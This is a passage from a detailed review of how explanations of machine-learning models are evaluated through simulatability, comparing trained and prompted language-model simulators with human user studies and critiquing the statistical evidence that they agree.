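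The explanations were highlighted words, and the student could learn from them in two ways. One method penalized the student during training when its attention (the weights with which it combines the words of a text) departed from the highlighted words. The other trained the student to predict both the teacher's output and which words were highlighted.

The researchers first checked that students benefit from highlights made by people. With 600 film reviews to learn from, human highlights raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the human highlights, with a correlation of −0.72 between the amount removed and the score. This suggests that a student responds to the quality of highlighting, at least when quality is reduced in this crude way. The test does not show whether a person would learn from the same highlights.

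They then compared seven attribution methods on a sentiment classifier, highlighting the 10% of words that each method ranked highest. Highlights based on the classifier's own attention scored best, and LIME was among the weakest. The framework had been designed to keep explanations from scoring well by merely encoding the label. Highlights that did this, by marking the first words of positive reviews and the next words of negative ones, did no better than having no explanation.

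For the human test, Pruthi and colleagues recruited 30 crowdworkers and divided them into three groups, which saw highlights from attention, highlights from LIME or random highlights. Each worker studied 40 reviews with the classifier's outputs and highlights, then predicted its outputs on 20 new reviews without highlights. The classifier had got half of the reviews wrong. The table compares the workers with one of the automated students, which learned from 1,000 or 2,000 reviews by matching its attention to the highlights.

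| Highlights | Student, 1,000 reviews | Student, 2,000 reviews | People, 40 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 68.0% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.0% |

Of the three kinds of highlights, the workers did best with the random ones, which gave the student its worst results. But none of the differences between the groups of workers was statistically significant, and the study was too small to settle the matter. If the published p-values come from ordinary t-tests on groups of ten, two groups would have had to differ by roughly 8 to 15 points for the difference to be significant, whereas the student scored about 3 points higher with attention highlights than with random ones.

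All three groups scored well above 50%, the score a worker would have earned by judging every review correctly. The workers may have learned something about the classifier, or they may have misjudged the same misleading reviews that it did. The group with meaningless highlights did no worse than the others, so there is no evidence that the explanations raised the scores.

Besides using different observers, the two tests differed in their examples. The student had at least 25 times as many, and a far smaller share of them were classifier errors. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch between the results. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checking explanations with their intended users wherever possible.

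### SimEvals: agents that see what the user sees

In 2022 a group at Carnegie Mellon University tried to bring the two tests closer together. Their method, SimEvals, trains a small neural network, called an agent, on the information that a participant in a user study would receive. If participants will see a data point, the model's prediction and an explanation, the agent gets all three in both training and testing. The researchers train a separate agent for each explanation method and compare the agents' accuracy on new examples. They intended SimEvals to help choose which methods to test in a user study, not to replace one.

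*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* compares agents and people on three tasks:

- **Predicting a model's output.** The model classifies people's incomes as high or low. The human results come from Hase and Bansal's earlier study.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** Participants saw a piece of furniture with its height, length and price, and had to say whether the model would raise the price if the item were longer.
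- **Detecting a data bug.** Participants saw plots of 1,000 explanations and had to say whether the model had trained on faulty data, in which an average value replaced some people's ages.

For each of the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Each worker practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

Besides LIME, the explanations were Anchors, SHAP and GAM. Anchors gives short rules that are usually enough to determine the model's prediction, and SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so those contributions are the explanation. The gains in the table are differences from the condition without explanations.

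| Task and explanation | Agent | People | Agent's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output:** LIME | 100% | 81.9% | +11.3 | +11.2 |
| Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| None | 88.7% | 70.7% | | |
| **Change:** LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | +39.4 | +20.8 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | +3.2 | −2.9 |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | | |
| **Data bug:** SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | +32.7 | +26.7 |
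| GAM | 100% | 64.4% | +32.7 | +23.7 |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | +8.6 | +7.3 |
| None | 67.3% | 40.7% | | |

The agents picked out the methods that clearly helped people. For both agents and people, LIME was the best method for predicting the effect of a change and the worst for finding the data bug. An agent that favoured one style of explanation could not have matched people on both tasks. In the new studies, the clear winners' advantage over the other conditions was statistically significant for people as well.

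When predicting the effect of a change, agents' and people's scores put the remaining methods in opposite orders. The agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. None of these differences was significant in people, and the agents' order changed with the number of training examples. It matched people's when there were 16 examples instead of 1,000. This result illustrates the researchers' warning that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

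They also state that when two agents differed significantly, people showed a similar significant difference. The first task doesn't fully support this. Anchors raised the agent's accuracy from 88.7% to 93.7%, well beyond the variation between runs, but the human gain from Anchors in Hase and Bansal's study was not significant (p = 0.23).

### Did SimEvals get the size of the effects right?

On the first task, the raw gains of the agent trained on 1,000 examples almost exactly match people's, but this is largely a coincidence because the agent's gains depend on training size. An agent trained on 32 examples gained 16.1 points from LIME and 9.8 from Anchors. The agent trained on 1,000 examples also had much less room to improve than people did. LIME removed all of its remaining errors but only about 38% of people's, so the normalised gains differ widely.

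A more basic problem with this comparison is that the agent and the people were doing different tasks, so the match in their gains is weak evidence on whether agents can stand in for people. Hase and Bansal's participants saw no explanations during the test. The agent did, and LIME's explanations included a predicted value from which it could nearly read off the output. When the researchers gave the agent only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy with 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, compared with 82.3% with no explanation. The comparison also covers only two of Hase and Bansal's five methods. One of the three omitted methods had raised people's accuracy by 5.3 points, slightly more than Anchors.

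The second task was a fairer comparison, and the agent's gain from LIME was nearly twice the workers' gain. The workers' scores also varied about twice as much with LIME as in the other conditions. Some workers had figured out how to use the numbers and did very well, while others never did. Their average gain of 20.8 points is not typical of either group, and a single trained agent cannot reproduce the difference between them.

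Pilot studies had shown that people's results were sensitive to the task's design. Workers struggled when an item had three or more features, so the final version had two. When the instructions defined importance scores in detail, some workers mistook the definition for a strategy and applied it instead of learning from feedback, so the researchers shortened the definition. An agent that receives the numbers directly has neither problem. The human results in the table therefore come from a task that the researchers had already simplified until people could do it.

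On the third task, the simulator's gains were reasonably close to the human gains and followed the same order, apart from a tie between SHAP and GAM. This was the best match of the three tasks, but the participants were looking for an error in the training data rather than predicting the model's outputs. Participants without explanations scored 40.7% on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing, so the human gains look larger than they would against a 50% baseline.

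### Later tests with analysts and alien patients

The evidence in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* came mostly from crowdworkers on artificial problems. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested SimEvals against an earlier experiment with professional fraud analysts. The analysts had seen online transactions with a fraud model's score and, in some conditions, an explanation from one of three attribution methods. Martin and colleagues trained agents on the same kind of information. Agents and analysts both had to decide whether the transaction was really fraudulent, so the test measures whether explanations help with a decision, not simulatability in the strict sense.

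The outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, where lower is better.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Agents | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score only) | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly beat the score alone, for either the agents or the analysts. Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals. The evidence is weak because the margins of error are wide and two studies with little statistical power will often both find no significant difference.

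Agents and analysts both did worst with LIME, but this may only mean that the LIME transactions were harder. Each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model alone, which uses no explanations, also did worst on the LIME set. The four conditions rank in the same order by the agents' performance as by the fraud model's.

The researchers also measured how well an agent's output separated individual transactions that analysts called fraudulent from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agents scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The fraud model's own score, with no agent involved, did just as well (0.70 to 0.73), so training a simulator did not improve predictions of what these analysts would decide.

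In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried instead to give the simulator some human limits. They used a decision tree with at most two splits in a row, trained it on 10 examples, and rounded every number it received to one significant figure. One version, meant to resemble a person in a hurry, added up only the two most important features. The explanations were sets of feature weights that the researchers had built to be as faithful as possible, to have few non-zero weights, or to stay nearly constant between similar inputs.

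The simulated users predicted 17 differences between types of explanation across three tasks, one of which was done both with and without time pressure. The researchers then tested these predictions on people. Participants judged the health of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help them. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about 10 per condition.

Seven of the 17 predicted differences held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-performing half of each condition. No significant difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction. This is the most encouraging result in this line of work, since a tool for shortlisting methods does the most damage when it discards the method people would have found best.

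The design favored the simulator, however. Nofshin and colleagues chose some test questions because the simulated users had answered them correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others, though they added other questions as a safeguard. Keeping only the better half of each group also narrows the spread within groups, which makes differences more likely to be significant. The figure of 13 therefore describes people who had found a way to use the explanations, and a developer can't limit an explanation's users to such people.

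Performance was most uneven on predicting the model's output, which needed the most mental arithmetic. Only one of the nine differences predicted for that task was significant among all participants, and none of the five under time pressure. Without the time limit, some participants were nearly perfect and others were close to guessing. Time pressure seemed to affect people more than the simulated users, even with the shortcut built in. People did better than the simulator on an easier task, spotting whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. They noticed that any weight other than zero meant the feature had been used, while the tree used a higher cut-off.

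### How the correlation came to be "established"

Researchers at first described these results cautiously. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, presents SimEvals as a way to save money but concludes that simulation cannot yet realistically replace human evaluation, because cognitive biases and other human factors also affect decisions. The SimEvals paper went further, listing the student-teacher test as a case where the simulator did not match people. That test had 30 participants and found no significant differences, so it could not establish a mismatch, but it did not show agreement either.

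Two years later, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) wrote without that caution in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They justified their use of a trained simulator by its "established positive correlation" with human evaluation. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, submitted in July 2026, reprints that work and also cites the correlation. It adds that automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies", citing Pruthi and colleagues.

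Their study reports no such correlation, only correlations between different automated students and between a student's accuracy and how much the human highlights were damaged. Its one experiment with people found no significant differences, and random highlights did best on average. Even a clear success would have been limited evidence for the simulators of Sun and colleagues, which see explanations at test time as well as in training. The closest human evidence for that design comes from Hase and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.29 on individual items, and from SimEvals, whose agents identified the clearly best explanations but did not reliably rank the rest.

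Some conclusions depend on the assumption that trained simulators agree with people. Sun and colleagues compared three forms of highlighting: single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases gave the highest simulatability in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved the simulator's score by up to 7.9 points. The researchers took this as a sign that pairs of phrases are useful to people, but no one in the study tried to predict a model's output with them. The thesis argues, partly because of the supposed correlation between simulators and people, that human evaluation is not necessarily required at this stage and can follow later. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that many researchers have replaced trained simulators with prompted language models, which the earlier human comparisons did not test.

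## Do prompted language models agree with people?

Researchers have compared prompted simulators with people since 2023, and their agreement depends heavily on the task. The better language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another when judging what an explanation implies. But a language model matched people's guesses about what a model would actually answer only about 60% of the time.

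### Judging what an explanation implies

Chen and colleagues made one of the early comparisons in 2023 and published it in 2024. They expected people to guess a model's answers in different ways, so they treated simulation as logical implication. Annotators read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and decided whether these implied an answer to a follow-up question. They could fill gaps with common sense, but where the explanation was relevant they had to follow it instead of their own beliefs. If no answer was implied, they marked the follow-up question as impossible to guess.

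Chen and colleagues gave the language models similar rules in a prompt with seven worked examples. In one example, a model claims that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a 20-pound macaque. The follow-up question is whether an elephant can defeat a tiger. The right response is that the model will answer no, because a tiger weighs far more than 1 pound. In three of the seven examples, the right response is that one cannot guess. For instance, an explanation about citrus trees in Ulaanbaatar gives no basis for guessing how the model would answer a question about palm trees there.

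The table shows agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, on two datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions. In Stanford Human Preference (SHP), the task model picks the more helpful of two replies to a post.

| | People with people | GPT-3.5 with people | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| SHP | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-3.5 fell well short of the human level on both datasets, and its agreement with people on SHP was barely above chance. GPT-4 came close to the human level on StrategyQA and slightly exceeded it on SHP, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that its judgments were less noisy than people's. But people agreed little with one another on SHP (a kappa of 0.265), so a simulator could match that level and still differ from any given person on many items.

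GPT-4 also tended to agree more with people on questions where people agreed more with each other. The correlation was 0.398 across 1,532 questions, which Chen and colleagues call strong, though it accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

Based on this evidence, the study used GPT-4 instead of people on SHP, but kept people for StrategyQA to ensure that its conclusions there held for human observers. As a result, people and GPT-4 never scored the same set of explanation methods on the same dataset, so the study tests item-level agreement but not ranking agreement. It also doesn't test simulatability gains, because nobody made predictions without an explanation.

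GPT-4 scored both its own explanations and GPT-3.5's on SHP, which is another concern. Chen and colleagues wanted simulators to fill gaps with human knowledge. They give the example of a model that states that omnivores can use chopsticks but does not classify pigs as omnivores. A person would wrongly expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, while a simulator that makes the same mistake about pigs might correctly predict a no. GPT-4's explanations may therefore have been easier for GPT-4 to apply than for people.

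Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to summarising news articles and answering medical questions, tasks with no single right output. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into points, such as "include the key event". Annotators then checked whether each point applied to a new article and whether it appeared in the task model's summary of that article.

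On the news task, average kappa was 0.54 between people and 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people. On the medical task, it was 0.74 between people and 0.65 between GPT-4 Turbo and people. GPT-4 Turbo therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on news, and somewhat less well on medicine, where its kappa with one annotator was 0.54 while every pair of people reached at least 0.73. The kappas between people are rough, because the three annotators for each task seem to have had only 3 of the 15 explanations of each type in common. On news, kappa between two people ranged from 0.35 to 0.71.

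This task is even further from prediction than Chen and colleagues' task. The annotators could see the model's output and only had to find things in it, so the kappas show that GPT-4 Turbo can check a text against a list much as people do.

Even so, the human and automated scores led to different conclusions about which explanations are better. In the human evaluation of news summaries, 89% of the points from post hoc explanations appeared in the new summary, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought explanations. In the larger automated evaluation, chain-of-thought explanations scored 6 to 9 points higher than post hoc ones for all three task models. The two evaluations used different samples and partly different task models, and the human one was small, so the reversal may be noise. But Limpijankit and colleagues base their claim that chain-of-thought explanations tend to work better for summaries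 only on the automated scores.

### Guessing what the model will answer

In January 2026, Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. Most of the students used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. Each trial showed a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. Participants had to guess how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, even if they thought that answer would be wrong. Those who had no idea still had to choose yes or no, and gave the lowest confidence rating. In a second phase, participants saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation added.

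The study used 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. Three language models wrote one follow-up apiece, and the other four were controlled edits:

- **Changed premise:** "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about what would happen if France had a president instead.
- **Added context:** the follow-up includes one or two supporting facts.
- **Swapped word:** a key term gives way to a close relative, as when "car" becomes "sports car".
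- **Changed quantity:** "all birds" becomes "some birds".

The next table shows people's accuracy and how often each of two prompted simulators made the same yes-or-no prediction as people. Each cell gives the figure without explanations, then the figure with them.

| Follow-up | People's accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo matches people | GPT-4.1 matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 53% → 54% | 56% → 60% |
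| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 47% → 44% | 44% → 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% → 58% | 61% → 56% | 64% → 74% |
| Changed premise | 36% → 40% | 35% → 30% | 34% → 60% |
| Added context | 76% → 82% | 78% → 82% | 66% → 48% |
| Swapped word | 76% → 80% | 74% → 74% | 60% → 48% |
| Changed quantity | 82% → 84% | 74% → 74% | 72% → 52% |
| All | 61.4% → 63.4% | 60.1% → 59.1% | 56.6% → 56.6% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest but measurable gain, yet it could easily be chance. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so if all predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

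√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to +7 points. The predictions are not independent, however. Each participant made many of them, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but participants also seem to have answered the same questions in both phases, which makes it smaller. In a paired test, a gain of 2 points, or about 14 extra correct predictions, would be significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions had switched between right and wrong. The published totals do not show how many did.

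People's confidence changed much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose from 3.21 to 4.38, or from about "moderately confident" to slightly above "confident". No group repeated the questions without explanations, so some of this increase may come from seeing the questions a second time. If the explanations caused most of it, they made people much more confident but hardly improved their predictions.

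The participants' notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up, and helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't discuss. One participant, reading an explanation that held only "if all conditions align", could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 once the conditions changed. Some explanations also misled people by being persuasive. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous, and abandoned a correct guess.

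### Why the simulators seemed to gain so much more

Hong and Roth's simulators gained far more from explanations than people did. Across the whole experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. These averages cover many more questions than the human study and include explanations from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 as well as GPT-4. The simulators gained about as much from GPT-4's explanations alone, so the difference is not due to the choice of explainer.

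A better explanation is that the simulators, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error. Simulators often declined when they had no explanation, which lowered their baseline accuracy. They declined less when they had one, so their accuracy could rise without their guesses getting any better. For example, without GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only about 44% of yes-or-no questions, fewer than random guessing would get, although about 84% of the guesses it did make were right.

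The table below shows the effect for GPT-4.1, averaged over the seven types of follow-up. It covers only GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations because one entry in the published figures for post hoc explanations shows GPT-4.1 getting more items right than it answered, which is impossible.

| GPT-4.1 | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which it guessed | 64.1% | 81.3% | +17.2 |
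| Correct, out of all items | 54.0% | 69.9% | +15.9 |
| Correct, out of its guesses | 84.0% | 85.8% | +1.8 |
| Correct, if a coin flip decided the rest | 72.0% | 79.3% | +7.3 |

The 16-point gain comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 attempting more items. Comparing it with people's gain requires knowing how accurate GPT-4.1 would have been on the items it declined if it had been forced to answer them. Its gain would have been about 7 points if it had guessed at random on those items, and about 2 points, the same as people's, if it had been as accurate on them as on the rest. The interval for people's gain extends to about 7 points, so there is little reason to think that GPT-4.1 benefits more from explanations than people do. Both gains are also too uncertain to show that they match.

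Hong and Roth report that GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the simulator, matched people on 60.1% of individual items without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger GPT-4.1 matched people on only 56.6% in both phases. If people and the simulator each answered yes half the time, 60% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.20. As with T5, the highest agreement a simulator could have reached is unknown, because Hong and Roth do not report how often two participants agreed.

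GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with people is also within 10 points of people's accuracy on every type of follow-up. One would expect this if the simulator were usually right and did not share people's mistakes. On changed premises, people did worse than chance, and GPT-3.5 Turbo usually made the opposite prediction to theirs. A simulator like this might help estimate how predictable GPT-4 is, but it would be poor at identifying which explanations mislead people.

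GPT-4.1's agreement figures for questions with explanations are harder to trust. People answered 82% of the added-context questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered about 82% of such questions correctly over the whole experiment. Two observers who are each right on 82% of the same yes-or-no questions must agree on at least 64% of them, but the published agreement is 48%. Either GPT-4.1 did much worse on the items that people saw, or one of the figures is wrong.

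### Implication and behaviour are different questions

Chen and colleagues and Hong and Roth both used StrategyQA, so the dataset does not explain why one study found near-human agreement and the other found so little. The tasks, however, differed. Chen and colleagues' task was to judge what an explanation implies, which takes only careful reading and a little common sense. The elephant example has one correct response under the rules, and a person and a language model can both find it without knowing how the task model behaves. Chen and colleagues' annotators had also passed an exam on these rules, which probably brought their judgments closer together.

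An observer who predicts a model's behaviour must also decide whether to believe its explanation. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 is asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answers yes and explains that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The explanation implies that GPT-4 will also say yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it says no. An observer judging what the explanation implies should answer yes, and the mismatch counts against the explanation, whereas an observer predicting behaviour should answer no if they suspect that GPT-4 will be inconsistent. Observers may differ widely in how much they trust the model, how much they rely on their own knowledge and how often they expect the model to repeat its first answer. Telling them to judge only what the explanation implies removes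 most of that variation.

Hong and Roth's comparison also mixes the two tasks. Their participants had to guess behaviour, while their simulators first decided whether the information allowed them to infer the answer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the instructions rather than from a difference between people and language models. A fairer test would give both the same instructions and the same forced choice. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives its simulator a task closer to the participants'. The simulator must predict the model's final answer as a single letter and is told that the model is not always accurate.

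High agreement on implication still helps researchers who want to know whether a model's behaviour is consistent with its explanations. But it does not show that a simulator can stand in for users trying to anticipate the model, which is what a simulatability gain is supposed to measure.

### Replaying whole user studies

Another way to validate a simulator is to give it the materials of a published user study and check whether its answers lead to the same conclusions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven language models. The original study compared causal explanations, which state why an AI system reached its decision, with counterfactual ones, which state what would have changed it. The system judged either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants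 rated how helpful the explanations were, then predicted the system's decisions on new cases and said how confident they were.

The original study included nine statistical tests of how explanation type, familiarity and their combination affected each of the three measures. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine outcomes. All seven models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations changed people's confidence more than their other responses, so a simulator that cannot reproduce confidence would miss the main effect.

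Qwen 2 72B reproduced all the outcomes for predictions, but its accuracy differed from people's, especially on the unfamiliar chemicals. Models tended to match people better when they were given their own earlier answers, and averaging repeated runs improved the match in 11 of 14 cases. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues caution that this was a single study of two similar kinds of explanation, and that the models' training data may have included the study's materials.

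*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) tried the same idea with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using adaptations of five user studies. It tested only whether the models ranked types of explanation in the same order as people had. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 across models and studies, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. This is the broadest evidence so far that prompted models can reproduce human rankings, but most of the five studies measured something other than prediction, such as how likely people were to watch a recommended film.

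The study closest to simulatability taught people to judge blood alcohol levels and then tested them on new cases. People scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither. Eight of the 14 models put the three conditions in the same order as people did, and five others correlated positively with people's results. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order would match people's one time in six and correlate positively half the time. Eight matches out of 14 is clearly better than chance, though the models are not independent of one another.

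The human side of the comparison is weaker because the gaps between neighbouring conditions were only 2.2 and 2.4 points, and the published margins of error don't include uncertainty in the human order. If another group of participants had ranked the conditions differently, all 14 results would change. The models also did a different task from the people. Kenny and colleagues suspected the models had already learned the formula for blood alcohol, so they replaced it with invented data and labels such as x1 and x2.

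Prior knowledge was a bigger problem in the study of when people rely on AI advice. One version asked participants to classify short biographies, and the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. Kenny and colleagues moved that version to an appendix and based the average on the other version, which used a table of personal data. The choice is reasonable and they disclose it, but the 0.65 average therefore leaves out a case where they knew the method worked poorly.

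They also note that errors which affect two methods about equally do not change their order. However, when people's scores for two methods differ by only 2 points, even slightly uneven errors could change the order. Collecting more responses from the simulator does not solve this, because a stable ranking can still differ from people's. In their data, 100 responses reproduced about 93% of a model's own pairwise orderings, and 300 reproduced about 97%. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such rankings to complement user studies, not to replace them.

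### Newer simulators and borrowed validation

Researchers often justify a new simulator by citing earlier results. Five months after the user study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5-mini to predict models' answers to reading questions, citing research in which language models approximate human judgments. Chain-of-thought explanations raised GPT-5-mini's exact-match score by 18 to 24 points, and post hoc explanations by only 3 to 4. Hong and Roth's participants had gained 2 points from both kinds together, on different questions, so users may benefit much less than GPT-5-mini did.

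Agreement between simulators doesn't show that they agree with people. Three recent models in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they could share tendencies that people lack. When simulators disagree, only human data can show which is closer to people. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, and a user might resemble either.

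## Does the ranking of explanations survive a change of simulator?

If two simulators rank explanations differently, at least one of them must differ from people, and a researcher who used only one cannot know which. Researchers can easily check for this by swapping the simulator, which requires no participants. In the few studies that have tried it, the best and worst explanations mostly kept their ranks when one prompted language model replaced another, but the size of the gains varied several-fold, and with one small model the gains became losses. Replacing a prompted simulator with a trained one also changed the order.

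### Early checks with trained simulators

Pruthi and colleagues recognised in 2020 that their scores depended on the student model, how it learned and how many examples it saw. They suggested that one would ideally average an explanation's benefit over many possible students. In practice, they tried a small set of students that differed in internal design and in how they learned from explanations, and found moderate to high agreement between the resulting rankings of attribution methods.

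The size of the benefit was less stable. The 6-point gain from human highlights with 600 film reviews came when the researchers steered the student's attention towards the highlighted words. When they instead trained the same kind of student to predict the highlights as a second task, its accuracy fell by 0.3 points. With 1,200 reviews, the first method raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the second by 1.4. The explanations and the student's design were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the student learned.

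Hase and colleagues also tested their methods for generating explanations with two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, in place of T5. Changing the generator shows whether a finding holds for other task models, but not whether another simulator would rank the same explanations in the same order.

Poché and colleagues cite *FRAME*, a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues, for the view that the choice of simulator determines which aspect of simulatability a test measures. If so, two simulators could rank explanations differently even if neither is faulty. One ranking might be right for a model that learns from thousands of explained examples, and the other for a reader who sees a single explanation. The choice between rankings would then depend on which simulator better resembles the people who will use the explanations.

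### How ConSim ranks explanations

ConSim, the framework that Poché and colleagues published in 2025, ranks concept explanations of text classifiers. Each test has three steps.

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and a list of the classes. If the condition includes explanations, it also sees each important concept as a short list of words, along with the classes that the concept counts for or against.
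2. It studies 20 texts with the task model's predictions. In some conditions, it also sees which concepts contributed to each prediction, and in others it skips this step altogether.
3. It predicts the task model's output on 20 new texts. These never come with explanations, to avoid label leakage.

In the published example, the task model sorts short biographies into ten occupations. One of its concepts, shown as "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", counts towards "dentist". So does another, shown as "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Anyone could guess the first link, but the second is a peculiarity of this classifier, so a simulator can learn it only from the explanation or the examples.

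To make such peculiarities matter, Poché and colleagues balance the texts, as Pruthi and colleagues did in their study with people. They choose 20 texts that the task model got right and 20 that it got wrong, spread them evenly over the classes, and divide them at random between the second and third steps.

Scores from different tests are not directly comparable, since predicting one of ten occupations is harder than predicting whether a review is positive. Poché and colleagues therefore treat each setting (one combination of dataset, task model, sample of texts, prompt type and so on) as a ballot that ranks the methods by score. They combine the ballots using Copeland's method, a system for counting ranked votes. For every pair of methods, they calculate the share of ballots on which one beat the other, counting a tie as half. A method's final rank depends on how many of these pairwise comparisons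 it wins or ties.

The voting makes very different tests comparable, but it discards the margins. A method that wins 51% of its ballots against a rival gets the same credit as one that wins 99%. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, for example, one concept method came clearly first, beating every rival in 60% to 66% of matched comparisons, yet its average lead over them was only 1.3 to 1.8 points of accuracy. Two simulators can therefore produce the same ranking even if the methods' scores differ widely under one and barely differ under the other.

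### Three prompted simulators and nearly the same order

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in their main experiment. They then compared it with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the settings, covering two datasets (the biographies, and tweets sorted by emotion) and two task models.

The comparison covers five ways of extracting concepts from the classifier's internal activity and two baselines. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes the activity as a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct the activity from a few active concepts at a time. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns that vary independently. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) compress the activity into as few dimensions as possible. One baseline treats single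 neurons as concepts, and the other provides no explanation.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single neurons | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| SAE | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ICA | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PCA | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No explanation | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 6 |

For *n* entries without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

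The rankings from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. The correlation is also 0.96 between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it is 0.93 between the two Gemini models. Only 17 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven entries correlate with a given order at 0.93 or higher, so chance is a poor explanation for the agreement.

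The ranking of ways to put concepts into words was also the same for all three simulators. They did best when each concept was described by the words that activate it most, second best with labels suggested by OpenAI's o1 model, and worst with no explanation.

The top of the first ranking is less certain than the correlations suggest. For at least some of the simulators, the differences between NMF and single neurons, between single neurons and SAE, and between SAE and ICA were not statistically significant. Near the top, the rankings differ only in whether SAE beats single neurons, and the test can barely distinguish those two methods. NMF, the leading concept method, also has no reliable advantage over simply listing the words that activate individual neurons.

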